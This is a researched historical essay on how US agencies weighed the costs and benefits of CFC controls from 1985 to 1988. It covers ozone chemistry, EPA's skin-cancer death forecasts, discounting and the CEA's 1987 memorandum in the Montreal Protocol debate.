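# The US cost-benefit analysis of CFC controls, 1985 to 1988

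## CFCs, the ozone layer and the rules for weighing a regulation

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are long-lived industrial gases. They release chlorine in the stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up, and the chlorine destroys ozone, which screens out part of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light at the ground and more skin cancer. Between 1986 and 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forecast how many more Americans would die of skin cancer without further restrictions on CFCs. Its last forecast was about 3.7 million extra deaths among people born before 2075. Government economists then compared the value of preventing those deaths with the cost of controls and found that the benefits were far greater.

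How officials used this result depended on when they had it. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the economists who advise the president, made a quick calculation in May 1987, four months before governments concluded the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs. Its short memorandum, Thomas Moore's *Ozone Background Paper* (1987), put the benefits of a freeze and a 20 percent cut at about 100 times the costs. The Reagan cabinet was then arguing over how strong a treaty to ask for. In June the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet body that reviewed the negotiating position, advised President Reagan that a cost-benefit analysis supported both steps. The National Security Archive published the CEA memorandum in *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) and credits it with helping to sway the cabinet debate, but concedes that Reagan's decision that month remains "something of a mystery".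 EPA's own, much fuller comparison of costs and benefits appeared only after the treaty, in support of the American rule that carried it out, and so came too late to affect the negotiation.

### The gases and the ozone layer

CFCs sold well because at ground level they were stable, non-corrosive, non-flammable and non-toxic. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle 1989), a law review article on the American rules, traces their spread. During the Second World War, government researchers found that insecticide worked far better as a fine spray, and personal care products in spray cans followed. In the 1960s manufacturers began to blow plastic foam with CFC-11 and cool cars with CFC-12. Electronics firms later adopted CFC-113 as a solvent. Halons, which are related gases containing bromine, were used in hand-held fire extinguishers and in systems that flood a whole room. Manufacturers produced far less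 halon than CFCs, but according to EPA figures that Nangle cites, a pound of halon threatened ozone 2.5 to 12.5 times as much as a pound of CFC.

Ozone (O₃) forms when sunlight splits oxygen molecules into single atoms, which then join other oxygen molecules. Other reactions break ozone up, and the two processes balance at a low level. At ground-level pressure, all the ozone overhead would make a layer about 3 millimetres thick. Ozone blocks the most damaging ultraviolet wavelengths completely and part of the next band, UV-B (290 to 320 nanometres), which causes skin cancer.

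In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how CFCs could upset this balance. Rain washes most pollutants out of the lower atmosphere within about a week, but no natural process there removes CFCs in any significant amount. They drift upward instead, which can take two to five years, until they rise above the ozone that had shielded them. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, and two reactions follow:

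Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The net effect is to turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end and can react with another ozone molecule, so NOAA's *20 Questions* (2010), from the US government's atmospheric scientists, classes it as a catalyst. Bromine from halons goes through a similar cycle.

Official accounts differ on how much ozone a single chlorine atom destroys. NOAA's *Twenty Questions* (2006) gives many hundreds of molecules before the atom reacts with another gas and the cycle breaks. An archived EPA page, *Brief Questions and Answers on Ozone Depletion*, gives more than 100,000. The figures may be compatible, because NOAA counts only the molecules destroyed before that reaction. The atom can later be released and destroy more ozone, so the EPA figure probably covers its whole time in the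 stratosphere.

CFCs also stay in the air for a long time. EPA's proposed rule in the Federal Register (1987) put the lifetime of some at over 120 years. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated that the world would have to cut emissions by about 85 percent just to hold CFC-11 or CFC-12 at its existing concentration. If emissions stayed constant, the concentration would keep rising for more than a century because the gases are removed so slowly. A government that waited for the damage to become obvious would therefore act too late, since the ozone layer would need many decades to recover even if production stopped immediately.

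### Why one country's cuts help every country

CFCs stay in the air long enough for winds to mix them through the whole atmosphere. A kilogram from a refrigerator in Ohio does as much harm over Australia as a kilogram from Sydney. The United States was the largest single user of several of these gases, but most of the chlorine over the country came from elsewhere. EPA estimated that the United States accounted for about 20 percent of world use of CFC-11, 30 percent of CFC-12 and nearly 40 percent of CFC-113.

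Protecting the ozone layer is a collective action problem because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose a cut costs a country C and brings the world benefits worth B, of which the country receives a fraction s. The world gains whenever B is larger than C, but the country itself gains only when sB is larger than C. When C is between sB and B, the cut is worth making, but no self-interested government will make it unless others do the same. Counting only its own country's costs and benefits, each government is also better off if the others cut and it does not.

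Under the same inequality, a country may still gain by acting alone if B is far larger than C, even when s is modest. EPA concluded in 1988 that the United States was in this position, because the benefits to Americans would be about 65 times the costs even if no other country made cuts.

### The aerosol ban of 1978

The United States had already made one large cut without a treaty. In the early 1970s, spray cans accounted for over half of US CFC use. After the 1974 hypothesis reached the newspapers, many shoppers stopped buying spray cans, and makers of pump sprays and of cans with hydrocarbon propellants advertised that their products contained no CFCs. In 1978 the Food and Drug Administration banned most CFC propellants in food, drugs and cosmetics, which had accounted for about 80 percent of the CFCs in aerosols, and EPA banned inessential uses in the rest. Together with the earlier fall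 in sales, the bans reduced CFC use in aerosols by about 95 percent. Canada, Sweden, Norway and Belgium adopted their own bans, but the European Economic Community as a whole settled for a 30 percent reduction.

The cuts made by the 1978 aerosol ban were very probably the cheapest available, since substitutes were already on sale. The remaining American uses were harder to replace. Of the American use that EPA could trace in 1985, rigid polyurethane foam took 62 percent of the CFC-11, while car air conditioners and large building chillers took more than half of the CFC-12. In the rest of the world, spray cans still took 39 percent of the CFC-11 and 47 percent of the CFC-12. A treaty that demanded equal percentage cuts from 1986 levels would therefore fall harder on American users than on their European competitors, who could still make the easy cuts. EPA measured every option against a no-controls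 baseline, a projected future without new regulation. That baseline already included the 1978 ban, so the later estimates cover only the costs and benefits of going further.

### Two legal rules

In 1977 Congress gave EPA power to act before the science was settled. It added section 157(b) to the Clean Air Act, which required the head of EPA to propose controls on anything that in his judgment "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and thereby to endanger public health or welfare. EPA said in the Federal Register that it did not have to prove that a chemical was in fact depleting ozone. Nangle thinks this standard is easier to meet than the one in the Toxic Substances Control Act, the basis for EPA's aerosol ban, which required the agency to show an "unreasonable risk".

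Under the section's second sentence, the regulations "shall take into account the feasibility and the costs of achieving such control". An agency can take costs into account and still adopt a rule whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs.

Executive Order 12291, which Reagan signed in 1981, was stricter. It allowed federal agencies to regulate only if the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs, and it required them to aim for the alternative with the largest net benefit. For any "major rule", which included any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency had to write a regulatory impact analysis describing the benefits and costs. EPA judged that its CFC rule would probably meet that threshold.

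A president's order cannot override a statute, however. The Justice Department's opinion on the draft order noted that all these requirements applied only "to the extent permitted by law". The order therefore required EPA to weigh costs and benefits, but the Clean Air Act determined whether it had to regulate. If the analysis had shown costs exceeding benefits, EPA would still have had a legal case for controls, though it would have faced much more resistance from the White House.

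Neither rule covered treaty negotiations, so neither required the CEA to calculate anything in May 1987. Moore was lobbying to add a paragraph on costs and benefits to a background paper that had none. The habit of weighing costs against benefits clearly came from the same source as the order, but it has since weakened. According to Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the current administration has told agencies to repeal or trim rules based on whether a statute requires them, regardless of how their benefits compare with their costs.

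### How the analysis values a death

To compare cancer deaths with the price of refrigerants, economists have to put a dollar value on the deaths. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which is not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $30 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $3 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $3 million, the figure EPA used in its 1988 analysis.

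Industry pays for CFC controls immediately, but most of the deaths they prevent would occur decades later. Economists reduce future sums by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate, because a dollar today can be invested and grow to more than a dollar later. The reduced sum is called the present value. For a benefit V that arrives in t years, at a discount rate r, it is V / (1 + r)ᵗ.

For example, a regulation might cost $200,000 today and prevent one death 50 years from now, a benefit valued at $3 million. The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of the benefit divided by the present value of the cost, and the net benefit is the present value of the benefit minus the present value of the cost.

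| Discount rate | Present value of the benefit | Benefit-cost ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | about $1,115,000 | 5.6 | about $915,000 |
| 6 percent | about $163,000 | 0.8 | about −$37,000 |

The death, its date and the cost are the same in both rows, but the measure is well worth its cost at 2 percent and fails at 6 percent. EPA's final analysis used 2 percent for its main results and 6 percent as a test, and EPA found its results more sensitive to this choice than to any other it tried. People who object to discounting in such cases say that a death in 2040 is no less bad than a death in 1990. Defenders reply that money invested now could buy more safety by 2040, so the rate applies to the resources and not to the worth of the person. The argument continues, and it matters most for long-delayed harms like this one.

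The option with the highest ratio of benefits to costs may not have the highest net benefit. For example, a first cut in emissions might cost $1 billion and bring benefits of $100 billion, a ratio of 100. A deeper cut might cost $10 billion more and bring another $30 billion in benefits. The overall ratio would drop to about 12, but the net benefit would rise from $99 billion to $119 billion, so society would be better off with the deeper cut. A very high ratio is good evidence that some action is worthwhile, but deciding how far to go requires comparing the extra benefit of each further step with its extra cost.

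### The documents in order

- **November or December 1986:** EPA's draft risk assessment, a forecast of ozone loss and its harms with no dollar values. EPA later gave December as the month it sent the draft to its Science Advisory Board, but the Federal Register notice records that the reviewers met in November. The revised version appeared late in 1987.
- **15 May 1987:** the CEA memorandum, which applied dollar values to EPA's forecast of deaths.
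- **16 September 1987:** the Montreal Protocol. Twenty-four countries agreed to freeze CFC use at 1986 levels, to cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998, and to freeze halons.
- **14 December 1987:** EPA's proposed rule to carry out the Protocol, with the draft regulatory impact analysis.
- **1 August 1988:** the final rule and the final regulatory impact analysis.

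## 1980 to 1986: how EPA came to forecast skin-cancer deaths

On 7 October 1980, two years after the aerosol ban, EPA announced that it might restrict other uses of CFCs. It did so in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to ask for comments before writing a rule. EPA proposed the rule more than seven years later.

EPA was responding to two reports issued by the National Academy of Sciences in December 1979. Rabin's *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981) gives their main figures. If the world went on releasing CFCs at the 1977 rate, the Academy expected the ozone layer eventually to thin by 16.5 percent, plus or minus 11.5 percentage points, with half of the loss coming within 35 years. If releases kept growing by 7 percent a year, it estimated a three-in-four chance that the eventual loss would exceed 30 percent.

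The Academy also forecast increases in skin cancer. Melanoma is uncommon but often fatal. Basal-cell and squamous-cell cancers, which doctors group as nonmelanoma, are far more common and much milder. For each 1 percent of ozone lost, the Academy expected about 4 percent more nonmelanoma cancer and about 2 percent more melanoma. A 16.5 percent loss would mean several hundred thousand extra nonmelanoma cases and several thousand extra melanomas a year in the United States. Rabin, a law professor who had recently worked at EPA, described nonmelanoma cancer as disfiguring but not fatal, yet it accounted for almost all the deaths in EPA's final forecast of 1988.

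### The proposed freeze

EPA considered waiting, freezing production or cutting it deeply. It preferred a freeze at current levels, with deep cuts to follow if other producing countries made them too. The United States released only about a third of the world's CFCs. American production was growing by an estimated 7 percent a year, and foreign production by 9 percent, according to industry data. EPA calculated that without controls the world would eventually lose 32 percent of its ozone, even if emissions stopped growing in 1990. An immediate 70 percent cut by the United States alone would have reduced the loss to 26 percent, preventing only about a fifth of the damage. Rabin thought such a cut might backfire by letting foreign producers believe that the Americans had solved the problem. But if the United States did nothing, other governments could easily do the same.

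EPA leaned towards using marketable permits to carry out the freeze. It would set a total, issue permits measured by the chlorine in each gas, and let firms trade them. A firm that could easily do without CFCs would sell its permits to one that could not. EPA would need to check the sales records of only five American producers, whereas equipment standards would have required inspecting thousands of users.

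EPA paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to work out the costs. RAND found that equipment standards would cost about twice as much as permits for the same reduction. The standards would also have left some of the largest uses untouched, including car air conditioners and building insulation. In *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982) examined about 100 ways to cut emissions from uses other than spray cans and judged that only nine could probably go ahead without serious economic trouble nationwide.

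A freeze on CFC production looked cheap. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated that holding production at the 1980 level would cost the American economy $342 million between 1980 and 1990 if firms and customers adjusted slowly, and $275 million if they adjusted sooner. Either way, the cost was roughly $30 million a year. Some makers of foam packaging might close, with up to 2,000 layoffs nationwide.

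These sums cover real resources, such as the extra labor and materials needed to do the same job with less CFC. A shortage also raises prices, which moves money from buyers to whoever holds the right to sell. Palmer and Quinn put these transfers at up to 12 times the resource cost, which could mean about $4 billion. The transfers are not a loss to the country as a whole, but the buyers who pay them could be expected to fight the rule. The money would go to the Treasury if EPA auctioned the permits, or to the recipients if EPA gave them away. Palmer and Quinn found in *Allocating Chlorofluorocarbon Permits* (1981) that every method involved some trade-off between efficiency, administrative cost and fairness. Rabin also questioned whether EPA had the legal power to raise revenue through an auction.

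### Why the proposal stalled

The chemical industry objected mainly to the evidence, which so far came entirely from computer models. It argued that the government should not act until someone had measured a significant loss of ozone caused by CFCs. Rabin replied that by the time the loss was measurable, emissions might already have passed the level that people could safely tolerate. This was a strong reply because the gases last so long, but it meant that firms would have to pay for a harm nobody had yet detected.

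Meanwhile, the forecasts were getting milder. Rabin noted that newer laboratory data on chemical reactions might lower the Academy's forecast from 16.5 percent to about 10 percent. *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem*, in the magazine Resources, considers a further reduction, to between 5 and 8 percent. It argues carefully against quick or wide-ranging action, on the grounds that the science was uncertain, that more controls would be expensive and that a few more years of emissions would teach scientists a good deal. But it also concedes that if the forecast were halved, the same damage would still occur, after about twice as long.

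World production gave little cause for alarm either. Companies in the non-communist developed world made 812.5 million kilograms of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974. According to EPA, annual output in the mid-1980s was only about 703 million kilograms, because falling use in aerosols had offset growing use in refrigeration, foam and air conditioning.

EPA seems never to have given a formal reason for not acting on the proposal. The milder forecasts and flat production were probably enough to remove the urgency, and the small effect of American action weakened the case further. The new administration also wanted evidence that a regulation's benefits exceeded its costs, but RAND had estimated only the costs of a freeze. As late as 1986, *Social Cost of Technical Control Options*, by Camm, Quinn and colleagues, updated the cost figures for American controls and left policymakers to decide whether the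 threat justified the controls.

### A lawsuit and a year of workshops

In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA. It argued that the 1980 notice amounted to a finding that CFCs threatened the stratosphere, so EPA had to either regulate promptly or withdraw the notice. The two sides and the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, settled in 1985. EPA agreed to decide on a proposed rule by 1 May 1987 and take final action by 1 November. The deadlines later moved to 1 December 1987 and 1 August 1988, which determined when the rule and its cost-benefit analysis came out.

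EPA's Stratospheric Ozone Protection Plan of January 1986 replaced the old notice. EPA promised to narrow the scientific uncertainties and to consider American rules alongside the treaty talks. It held workshops in March and May on future CFC demand and ways to reduce it, a conference in June on health and the environment, and workshops in July and September on control strategies. Foreign governments took part in a parallel series of meetings. They had failed to agree on limits in 1985 and had decided to review the technical questions before negotiations resumed in December 1986.

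Forecasts of ozone loss already clearly depended on the assumed rate of CFC growth. In February the Los Angeles Times (1986) described an EPA report in which growth of 4.5 percent a year would destroy as much as 60 percent of the ozone by the middle of the 21st century, while growth of 2.5 percent would destroy 26 percent by 2075. By then RAND expected growth of about 3 percent a year for at least ten years, less than half the American rate it had forecast in 1980.

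A paper from the September workshop, held in the archive of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 1986), starts from the textbook rule that governments should tighten controls until the costs of regulation just equal the benefits. It calls such precision "simply impracticable" because nobody could value the costs and benefits well enough. It recommends choosing between broad limits on quantity or price and direct controls on particular products. EPA was about to attempt at least the physical half of the calculation, which was to estimate how many deaths would result from emissions.

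### How much CFC the world would use

EPA's risk assessment, Hoffman's *Assessing the risks of trace gases that can modify the stratosphere* (1987), has five volumes, including one on ultraviolet radiation and melanoma. EPA reprinted the summary findings in its 1988 regulatory impact analysis. EPA staff and contractors built a model that calculated how CFC use would change ozone, how that would change ultraviolet light at the ground, and how many extra skin cancers and cataracts would result.

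To forecast CFC use, they looked at demand for goods such as refrigerators, computers and car air conditioners, and at how CFC use had risen with economic activity. They expected use to grow if governments did nothing. Since no one could forecast an industry's output for most of a century, they also ran six scenarios to cover a wider range than they thought likely. These ranged from an 80 percent cut in world CFC use by 2010 to average growth of 5 percent a year from 1985 to 2050. The central growth rate was 2.5 percent a year.

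At 2.5 percent annual growth, use in 2050 would be about five times its 1985 level, and at 5 percent it would be about 24 times. The 80 percent cut would leave use at a fifth of the 1985 level. Doubling the growth rate therefore raises use in 2050 nearly fivefold, and EPA named the future growth of CFCs and halons as the greatest single uncertainty in the assessment.

### From CFCs to ozone

For its main calculations, EPA used a one-dimensional model from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre. This kind of model simulates the chemistry at each height in a single average column of air and ignores differences between places. Since 1975, scientists had repeatedly run one test case, with emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 held at their 1974 level. The average result was an eventual ozone loss of 12.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. EPA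 considered the results fairly consistent, and no run showed a gain. But the standard deviation was nearly a third of the average, which helps explain why industry could dismiss the forecasts in the early 1980s.

Two-dimensional models, which add latitude, suggested that the global loss could be worse than the simpler model indicated. They predicted the heaviest losses in spring and at latitudes above 40 degrees. Both kinds of model reproduced many features of the atmosphere but did not match the observed amounts of some gases, and EPA said that this lowered its confidence in them.

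The ozone forecasts also depended on gases that EPA was not trying to regulate. Carbon dioxide and methane either add ozone or slow its loss. With CFC use constant, the models showed ozone falling slightly and then rising if these gases kept increasing, but falling if they grew more slowly. EPA's results for 2075 ranged from a gain of about 3 percent to a loss of more than 50 percent. The gain came partly from unchecked growth in these greenhouse gases, which offset the effect of CFCs.

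Measurements still gave some support to industry's 1981 objection. Ground instruments showed no statistically significant change in total ozone between 1970 and 1983. Early data from the Nimbus-7 satellite suggested a fall of 4 to 6 percent over several years, but nobody had yet verified them, and a scientific panel later found that the satellite's instrument had drifted. The clear exception was Antarctica, where the British Antarctic Survey had reported in 1985 that ozone was falling sharply each spring. By the time of the assessment, the seasonal loss there had reached as much as 50 percent.

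No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. EPA did not know whether chlorine, air movements or changes in the sun had caused it, or whether anything similar could happen elsewhere, so it left the hole out of its calculations. This was defensible in 1986, since EPA could hardly have extrapolated from a loss it could not explain. But scientists later established that CFCs were the cause. The models had therefore omitted a way that CFCs destroy ozone, and this omission made the forecast more likely to be too low than too high.

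### From ozone to skin cancer

Short ultraviolet wavelengths do the most harm. At 300 nanometres, radiation damages DNA about 300 times as effectively as at 320. To estimate how a loss of ozone changes the harmful dose, scientists weight each wavelength by the damage it does, using a curve called an action spectrum. EPA tried one for DNA damage and another for erythema, the reddening of sunburned skin. With either spectrum, a 1 percent loss of ozone raises the harmful dose by more than 1 percent.

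EPA then applied the following formula, which it also used in its 1988 analysis:

Fractional change in incidence = (1 + fractional change in exposure)ᵇ − 1

Incidence is the rate of new cases, and b is the dose-response coefficient. For small changes, b is roughly the percentage rise in incidence for each 1 percent rise in exposure. EPA's middle estimate of b for squamous-cell cancer in white men, using the DNA curve, was 2.03. At that value, a 10 percent rise in exposure leads to about 21 percent more cases (1.10^2.03 ≈ 1.21), and a doubling of exposure leads to about four times as many (2^2.03 ≈ 4.1).

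The coefficients differed considerably by cancer type and sex. In the table, the range for b is one standard error either side of the middle value.

| Cancer and group | b (range) | Extra cases if exposure rises 10 percent | Total cases if exposure doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous-cell, white men | 2.03 (1.42 to 2.64) | 21 percent | 4.1 times as many |
| Squamous-cell, white women | 2.22 (1.47 to 2.98) | 24 percent | 4.7 times as many |
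| Basal-cell, white men | 1.29 (0.93 to 1.65) | 13 percent | 2.4 times as many |
| Basal-cell, white women | 0.74 (0.32 to 1.16) | 7 percent | 1.7 times as many |

An error in b has little effect on the forecast when exposure changes only slightly, but the effect grows with the change in exposure. For squamous-cell cancer in white men, the low and high values of b give 14 and 29 percent more cases if exposure rises by 10 percent, and 2.7 and 6.2 times as many if exposure doubles. EPA's worst scenarios were therefore less certain at this stage of the calculation, as they were at the earlier stages.

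EPA multiplied these rates by the future American population, divided by age, sex and latitude. It counted only white people and assumed that nobody else would be affected. *Declaration of Reva Rubenstein, Ph.D* (2006), a court statement on EPA's behalf, explains that ICF, an EPA contractor, developed the health model in the mid-1980s and that the model holds people's exposure habits constant over time. The forecast would therefore be too high if Americans came to avoid the sun, and too low if they spent more time in it. Rubenstein, who had worked on the assessments at EPA and later joined ICF, considered any prediction of such changes speculative.

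The evidence on melanoma was weaker. Researchers had not managed to turn pigment cells cancerous with UV-B in the laboratory. Studies of patients, including large ones comparing people with and without the disease, suggested that UV-B was an important cause. EPA estimated that a 1 percent rise in exposure would increase melanoma by 0.5 to 1 percent. Most of the forecast did not depend on this evidence, because nonmelanoma cancers made up over 95 percent of the change in cases.

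Skin cancer dominated the assessment partly because EPA knew how to quantify it. EPA thought the greatest risks worldwide might be to plants, aquatic life and the immune system. It had some experimental results on each, but knew too little to estimate the total harm from them, and it left out of the model any effect it could not quantify.

### From cases to deaths

About 25,000 Americans developed melanoma each year, and about 5,000 died of it. Nonmelanoma skin cancer killed only about 1 percent of patients, though EPA admitted that its information was limited. But because there were more than 400,000 new nonmelanoma cases a year, a severalfold increase could cause many deaths.

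The death rate also depends on the mix of cancers. In its 1988 calculations, EPA assumed that 0.31 percent of basal-cell cases and 3.75 percent of squamous-cell cases would be fatal. Without ozone loss, it expected a little over three basal-cell cases for each squamous-cell case, for an average death rate of about 1.1 percent. But squamous-cell cancer responds more strongly to ultraviolet light, so it makes up a larger share of the extra cases caused by ozone loss. If the extra cases divide equally between the two cancers, about 2 percent are fatal. This agrees with the risk assessment, in which extra deaths were about 1.5 to 2 percent of extra cases.

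EPA's later total of 3.7 million deaths depended most on its death rate for squamous-cell cancer, which accounted for about 3.2 million of them. If the true rate were half of EPA's figure, the total would fall by more than 40 percent. Leaving out melanoma altogether would lower it by only about 5 percent.

Across the six scenarios, the projected change in skin cancer ranged from more than 200 million extra cases to about 6.5 million fewer. These are lifetime cases among Americans then alive or born by 2075, and most would occur in people not yet born. EPA estimated the statistical error at about plus or minus 50 percent and said it could not quantify some other uncertainties. An error of 50 percent could not turn a rise of 200 million into a fall. The outcome depended mostly on how much CFC the world produced, which governments could control.

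### The 40 million cases and 800,000 deaths

Most Americans who heard of EPA's forecast heard the same two numbers, 40 million additional skin cancers and 800,000 deaths in the United States by 2075. Science News published *EPA Estimates Major Long-Term Ozone Risks* on 15 November 1986, and the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion* later described the numbers as a preliminary EPA estimate from that month. Montague reported the same numbers in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News on 5 January 1987 and added that the risk assessment behind them still had to go through review. The numbers evidently came from EPA's draft of late 1986, not the version it published in October 1987.

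Both figures assumed that CFC emissions would keep growing at recent rates. This was a middle scenario, probably the one with growth of 2.5 percent. According to Montague, EPA also estimated that the risks would be 90 percent lower if the world reduced its use of CFCs and four times as high if use grew faster. For deaths, that gives a range of about 80,000 to 3.2 million, which most people who repeated the 800,000 figure did not mention.

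The newspapers were probably wrong about the date as well. Montague placed the deaths in "the next 88 years", which also ends in 2075. But in the published assessment, EPA counted people born through 2075, and someone born in 2070 would be most at risk well into the twenty-second century. If the draft used the same population, as seems likely, a large share of the 800,000 would die after 2075. The later dates hardly change the severity of the forecast, but they matter a great deal when economists discount future deaths, as those in the White House did the next spring.

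### The scientific review

EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the draft at the end of 1986 and the executive summary again in January 1987. EPA revised the whole work, and panel members reviewed it again before publication. In its closing letter, the Board wrote that EPA "had adequately responded to the subcommittees advice on all major scientific issues".

The letter is a real but limited endorsement. The reviewers accepted that EPA had dealt with their scientific criticisms, but no reviewer could have vouched for the growth of an industry up to 2050. The letter is dated 29 January 1988, so when the cabinet argued over the treaty in the spring of 1987, outside scientists had examined the forecast twice but had not yet formally approved it.

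## November 1986 to June 1987: the estimates in the dispute over the American position

The State Department settled its aims for the treaty before anyone in the government had calculated a benefit-cost ratio. On 28 November 1986 it authorized its diplomats to negotiate under a procedure called Circular 175, a name officials came to use for the mandate. The United States would seek an early freeze on emissions of the most damaging gases, then scheduled cuts, perhaps as deep as 95 percent, exempting only limited uses for which industry had no substitute. Regular scientific reviews could change the timetable, the target or the list of chemicals.

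John Negroponte, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the environment, wrote the request for this authority. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, attached the request to a briefing the next June, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987). Negroponte conceded that nobody could yet determine a safe level of emissions and that the risks to health and ecosystems were hard to quantify. He defended deep cuts as insurance while research continued, and as a way to push industry towards substitutes on a schedule it could plan for. He also argued that deep cuts would avoid a dispute about fairness. Developing countries could demand a share of the market if a treaty merely capped world output, but they would have little reason to expand their use of products that deep cuts would soon make obsolete.

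Negroponte wanted a treaty partly because the Clean Air Act might force EPA to regulate American firms even if other countries did not act, which would put those firms at a disadvantage. Industry had also become easier to deal with since September 1986, when the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy dropped its total opposition to controls and accepted the idea of a global limit on the growth of production capacity.

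### The draft treaty and its opponents

Negotiators met in December, in Vienna in February 1987 and in Geneva in April. At the end of the Geneva round, several heads of delegation drew up a compromise, which officials called the chairman's text:

- a freeze at 1986 levels within about two years of the treaty taking effect
- a 20 percent cut about two years after the freeze
- a further 30 percent cut, either six years after the treaty took effect if a majority of members voted for it, or eight years after unless two-thirds voted against it

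If members could not agree, the six-year version of the last step would lapse, whereas the eight-year version would go ahead. American officials called the eight-year version "automatic", and much of the later argument in Washington was about whether cuts should be automatic. According to a State Department report on the round, no delegation formally accepted the package, and Canada, the Nordic countries, Switzerland and New Zealand thought it might be too weak. The package was weaker than the American mandate because any cut beyond 50 percent would need a later decision.

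Opposition within the administration had begun by February. According to the National Security Archive, Paul Gigot, a Wall Street Journal editorial writer on a White House fellowship, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He preferred a freeze. By May the main opponents were Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Officials at the Commerce Department and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal spending and regulation, shared some of their doubts.

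The critics first objected to the science. Above 35 kilometres, instruments had measured as much as 30 to 50 percent more ozone than the models predicted, and ground stations still showed no trend in total ozone. Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, planned to tell the Senate in mid-May that early evidence from an Antarctic expedition appeared to implicate chlorine chemistry. That evidence was inconclusive, but it suggested greater danger.

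Interior also thought the treaty was unfair. Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, reported to Secretary of State George Shultz that Interior wanted Europe and Japan to first ban CFCs in spray cans, as the United States had done in 1978. When American diplomats had proposed this four years earlier, other countries replied that Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans, even with the ban, and that most of the long-lived CFCs already in the air came from American production. A State Department paper warned that raising the demand again might revive proposals to divide up the market, under which the United States had the most to lose. Interior's complaint was reasonable, but pursuing it would probably have cost American industry more than it gained.

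Hodel also complained, correctly, that neither the president nor the cabinet had reviewed the American position. Several agencies had approved Circular 175, but only at staff level. On 12 May Ralph Bledsoe, the executive secretary of the Domestic Policy Council, told his White House superior that several cabinet agencies wanted a review, and proposed a meeting on 20 May.

### The first dollar figures

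EPA had meanwhile begun to estimate what controls would cost. Bledsoe's file, the Reagan Library's *330* (2024), contains Senate testimony that Eileen Claussen, an EPA official, drafted on 8 May. EPA's consultants had divided the use of CFCs and halons into 81 applications and listed over 600 ways to reduce it. Claussen thought existing technology might cut use by up to 30 percent at a cost of about 15 cents per kilogram. For instance, electronics firms could recapture their solvent, and car makers could use another gas to test air conditioners for leaks.

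She set these costs beside EPA's forecast of deaths but did not put a dollar value on the deaths. If CFC use grew by 2.5 percent a year, she expected about 2 million additional skin-cancer deaths among Americans alive in 1987 or born by 2075. A worldwide freeze would prevent 1.8 million of them, and a 50 percent cut would prevent 1.9 million.

The freeze accounts for most of the avoided CFC use in such a forecast because use would otherwise grow. If world use was 100 units in 1986 and grew by 2.5 percent a year, it would reach nearly 500 by 2050. A freeze would avoid almost 400 units in that year, and a 20 percent cut would avoid another 20. The further 30 percent cut would avoid 30 more, about 7 percent of the total avoided. Even so, a freeze alone would not have protected the ozone layer, because CFCs would have kept building up in the atmosphere.

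On 15 May Bledsoe circulated a draft of the paper that cabinet members would receive before their meeting. The draft had no estimate of costs or benefits. The same day Thomas Moore, one of the CEA's three members, sent him a paragraph to add. Moore took the number of deaths from EPA's risk assessment and applied what he called standard assumptions for valuing lives and discounting the future. The last column below follows from his figures.

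| Step | American deaths prevented | Present value of benefit | Value per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20 percent cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | $1.34 million |
| Further 30 percent cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | $1.35 million |

The first dollar figure in the memorandum appears to be $1,328 billion, but the surviving copies are damaged there and it could be misread as $328 billion. The lower figure would imply a value of only $330,000 for each death in the first row, a quarter of the value in the second row, and a benefit-cost ratio of 25. Moore wrote that the ratio was about 100 to 1, and dividing $1,328 billion in benefits by his upper limit of $13 billion in costs gives 102.

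Moore called his result a lower bound because he had counted only deaths, leaving out nonfatal skin cancers, cataracts and every effect on crops, fish and climate. But it was a lower bound only if EPA's forecast was right, and EPA's numbers were still changing. The newspapers had reported 800,000 deaths without controls, Claussen's draft had 2 million, and Moore credited the full 50 percent cut with preventing just under 1.1 million. He did not explain why his figure was so much lower than Claussen's. The treaty would allow developing countries some growth, which may account for part of the difference.

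### The cost side

The cost estimates varied even more than the deaths, partly because they covered different gases and periods.

| Whose estimate | Measure | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 8 May | Freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 | about $200 million, 1985 to 2000 |
| EPA, 8 May | 30 percent cut | about $700 million, 1985 to 2000 |
| Industry, as the CEA reported it | Freeze | about $1 billion to 2000 |
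| EPA, as the CEA reported it | 30 percent cut in all the controlled gases | $3 billion to $4 billion to 2000 |
| CEA | Freeze and 20 percent cut | at most $13 billion in total, discounted |

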